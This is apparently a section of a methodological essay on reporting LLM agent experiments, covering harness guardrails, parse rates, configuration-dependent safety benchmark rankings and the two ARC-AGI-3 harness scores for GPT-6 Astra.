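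Downes and colleagues tested how much such details matter by rebuilding a published game in which 24 agents try to settle on the same letter. After an unreadable reply, the code in one version asked again and then chose at random, while the code in the other chose at random straight away. Each version settled on the letter M in seven of 20 runs. They attribute the matching results to the low failure rate, under 1% of calls. But a run had about 200 calls, so a failure rate of 0.5% would cause at least one failure in about 63% of runs if failures were independent. With only 20 runs per version, the test could also have missed a large effect.

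Leaving out a different detail changed the result completely. In the original study, each model was told to answer as an outside observer, not as a player. When Downes and colleagues omitted this instruction, all 20 runs settled on M. They used a different model, so the result may not hold for the original one, but it supports putting important details where readers expect to find them, since a guardrail described only in an appendix is easy to miss.

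*TaMPERing with Large Language Models* (2025), a guide for public administration research, includes parsing and cleaning in its minimum reporting standard, because leaving them out hides how often the model failed to comply. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) introduced *GUIDE-LLM*, a checklist under which researchers report separately on models used for different purposes. This matters for guardrails because a model that labels deception in game logs may have a different parser and defaults from the players.

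### Rankings that depend on the configuration

In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang and colleagues cite a study showing how much a harness can matter even without forced actions. In that study, *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) scored three small open-weight models on five safety-related benchmarks, varying the prompt template, the randomness of the replies, the number of worked examples and the scoring method. Four benchmarks had 48 configurations each, and the fifth, CrowS-Pairs, had 12.

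For a pair of models A and B, let *N*₊ be the number of configurations in which A scores higher, *N*₋ the number in which B does, and *N* the total. Their flip rate is

min(*N*₊, *N*₋) / *N*.

The flip rate is zero if the two models never swap places, and it cannot exceed 50%. On every benchmark, at least one pair of models swapped places. The highest flip rate on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, was 47.9%, meaning 23 of the 48 configurations favoured one model and most or all of the rest favoured the other. On XSTest, a test of excessive refusal, all six possible rankings of the three models appeared.

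The result for all five benchmarks depends on which configurations count as reasonable. If we exclude the prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, no pair swaps places on CrowS-Pairs. The models also have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the flip rates may not apply to the strongest current models.

The configuration included parsing. One scoring method uses a parser to extract an answer from the model's text, while the other compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed options. Switching between them changed one model's TruthfulQA score by as much as 46.8 percentage points, although the two methods measure somewhat different things. On ToxiGen, a test of recognising hateful language, the parser could extract an answer from only 88% of replies to the step-by-step prompt on average, and from 48% in the worst configuration.

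Li and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only configurations in which the parser read at least 95% of every model's replies. The rankings still reversed on every benchmark, so unreadable replies can't fully explain the reversals. Agent researchers could run the same check on their own comparisons.

Li and colleagues propose a disclosure template, the GRID card, to make such dependence visible. It records the configuration, the score, the range of scores under other configurations, how stable the ranking is, and what the researchers did not vary. The card includes the scoring method but has no separate fields for the parse rate, the treatment of unreadable replies, or overrides. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that someone could game the card by choosing which other configurations to include.

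Their paper follows two practices that would also help when disclosing guardrails. It separates the choices the researchers fixed in advance, such as the configurations, from those they made after seeing results, such as which comparisons to highlight. It also reports a bug in an earlier version of the harness, which cut the end off long prompts and so removed the test question. Logging the prompt the model actually received, rather than the intended one, would expose this kind of fault.

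### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

A benchmark can also report two configurations side by side. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games.

The harnesses differ in how they manage context, not in whether they choose moves for the model. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can keep using earlier work.

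ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to test a model with the features its developer built for it. It plans to report and label both on its leaderboard from now on.

The two headline scores are the best from each harness, and they come from different levels of reasoning effort. At maximum effort, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%. Two levels lower, at "high", they were 54.8% and 99.9%. ARC Prize publishes the results for all six levels, so readers can compare the harnesses at the same level. The results don't show how much of the gain came from retained reasoning and how much from compaction, because the Provider Adapter adds both.

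Labels are easily lost when other people repeat a score. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% score without naming the harness in the same sentence. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that people, including TNW itself, widely compared that score with 7.8% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with 62.7%.

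That is still a large improvement, but the mismatched comparison makes gains from the harness look like gains from the new model. These features also help Sol. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), retaining reasoning and enabling compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

A paper about an agent with guardrails should state next to every score, including in the abstract, whether the guardrails were on. For example, a hypothetical paper could report "59% with the meeting rule, 47% without it".

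### Released code

A paper that releases its code should still report how often each rule fired. Code gives the most exact statement of a rule, and readers can use it to settle questions that the prose leaves open, such as whether ARIA ever presses the emergency button without a decision by the planner. But how often the rule fired depends on what the models wrote, which the code doesn't show. Running the code again may not recover the original counts, since a company can change or withdraw a hosted model.

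Published code also leaves out more than one might expect. Downes and colleagues reviewed 28 simulations, counting anything they could find in the papers or linked materials. In 77% of cases, they still could not determine the details of how the researchers built prompts and parsed replies, and no paper fully specified its main model call.

Readers also need to know which version of the code produced each result. Nakatsu and Wang ran 26 of their 30 negotiations on one version and the other four on the previous version. They name both and explain that the newer one only added a way to retry failed calls, which it used once in each of two runs. They also release their logs. Code with complete logs comes much closer to full disclosure, but every reader then has to do counting that the researchers could have done once.

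### The cost of reporting

Full reporting need not take much extra work, even for a harness with as many rules as ARIA, because the experiment already produces the decisions that researchers need to count. If the harness saves the proposed action, the executed action and the provenance of each, a short script can produce every override count in the sample table. Describing the rules can be just as easy. Downes and colleagues designed their template so that a configuration file can serve as the documentation, without a separate prose description.

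Researchers have to start saving data before the runs, because they can't recover a discarded reply. Where logs are missing, they can at least report the gap, as Nakatsu and Wang do for three interrupted attempts whose agent-side logs they did not keep. Providers also often hide some of the model's reasoning. Andric, for example, could not see the built-in reasoning in the negotiation study. In such cases, researchers should log everything the provider returned and state in the paper that the reasoning was hidden.

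Reading a sample of replies for refusals and misparsed choices takes time, so researchers should focus on the situations that matter most to their claim, such as a crewmate standing beside a body.

Only the results without the rule require new runs. In the invented example, the researchers continued 91 saved games instead of playing 200 new ones from the start. If they couldn't do this, they could still report how many games the rule affected and the resulting bounds, and limit their claim to the model and the rule together.
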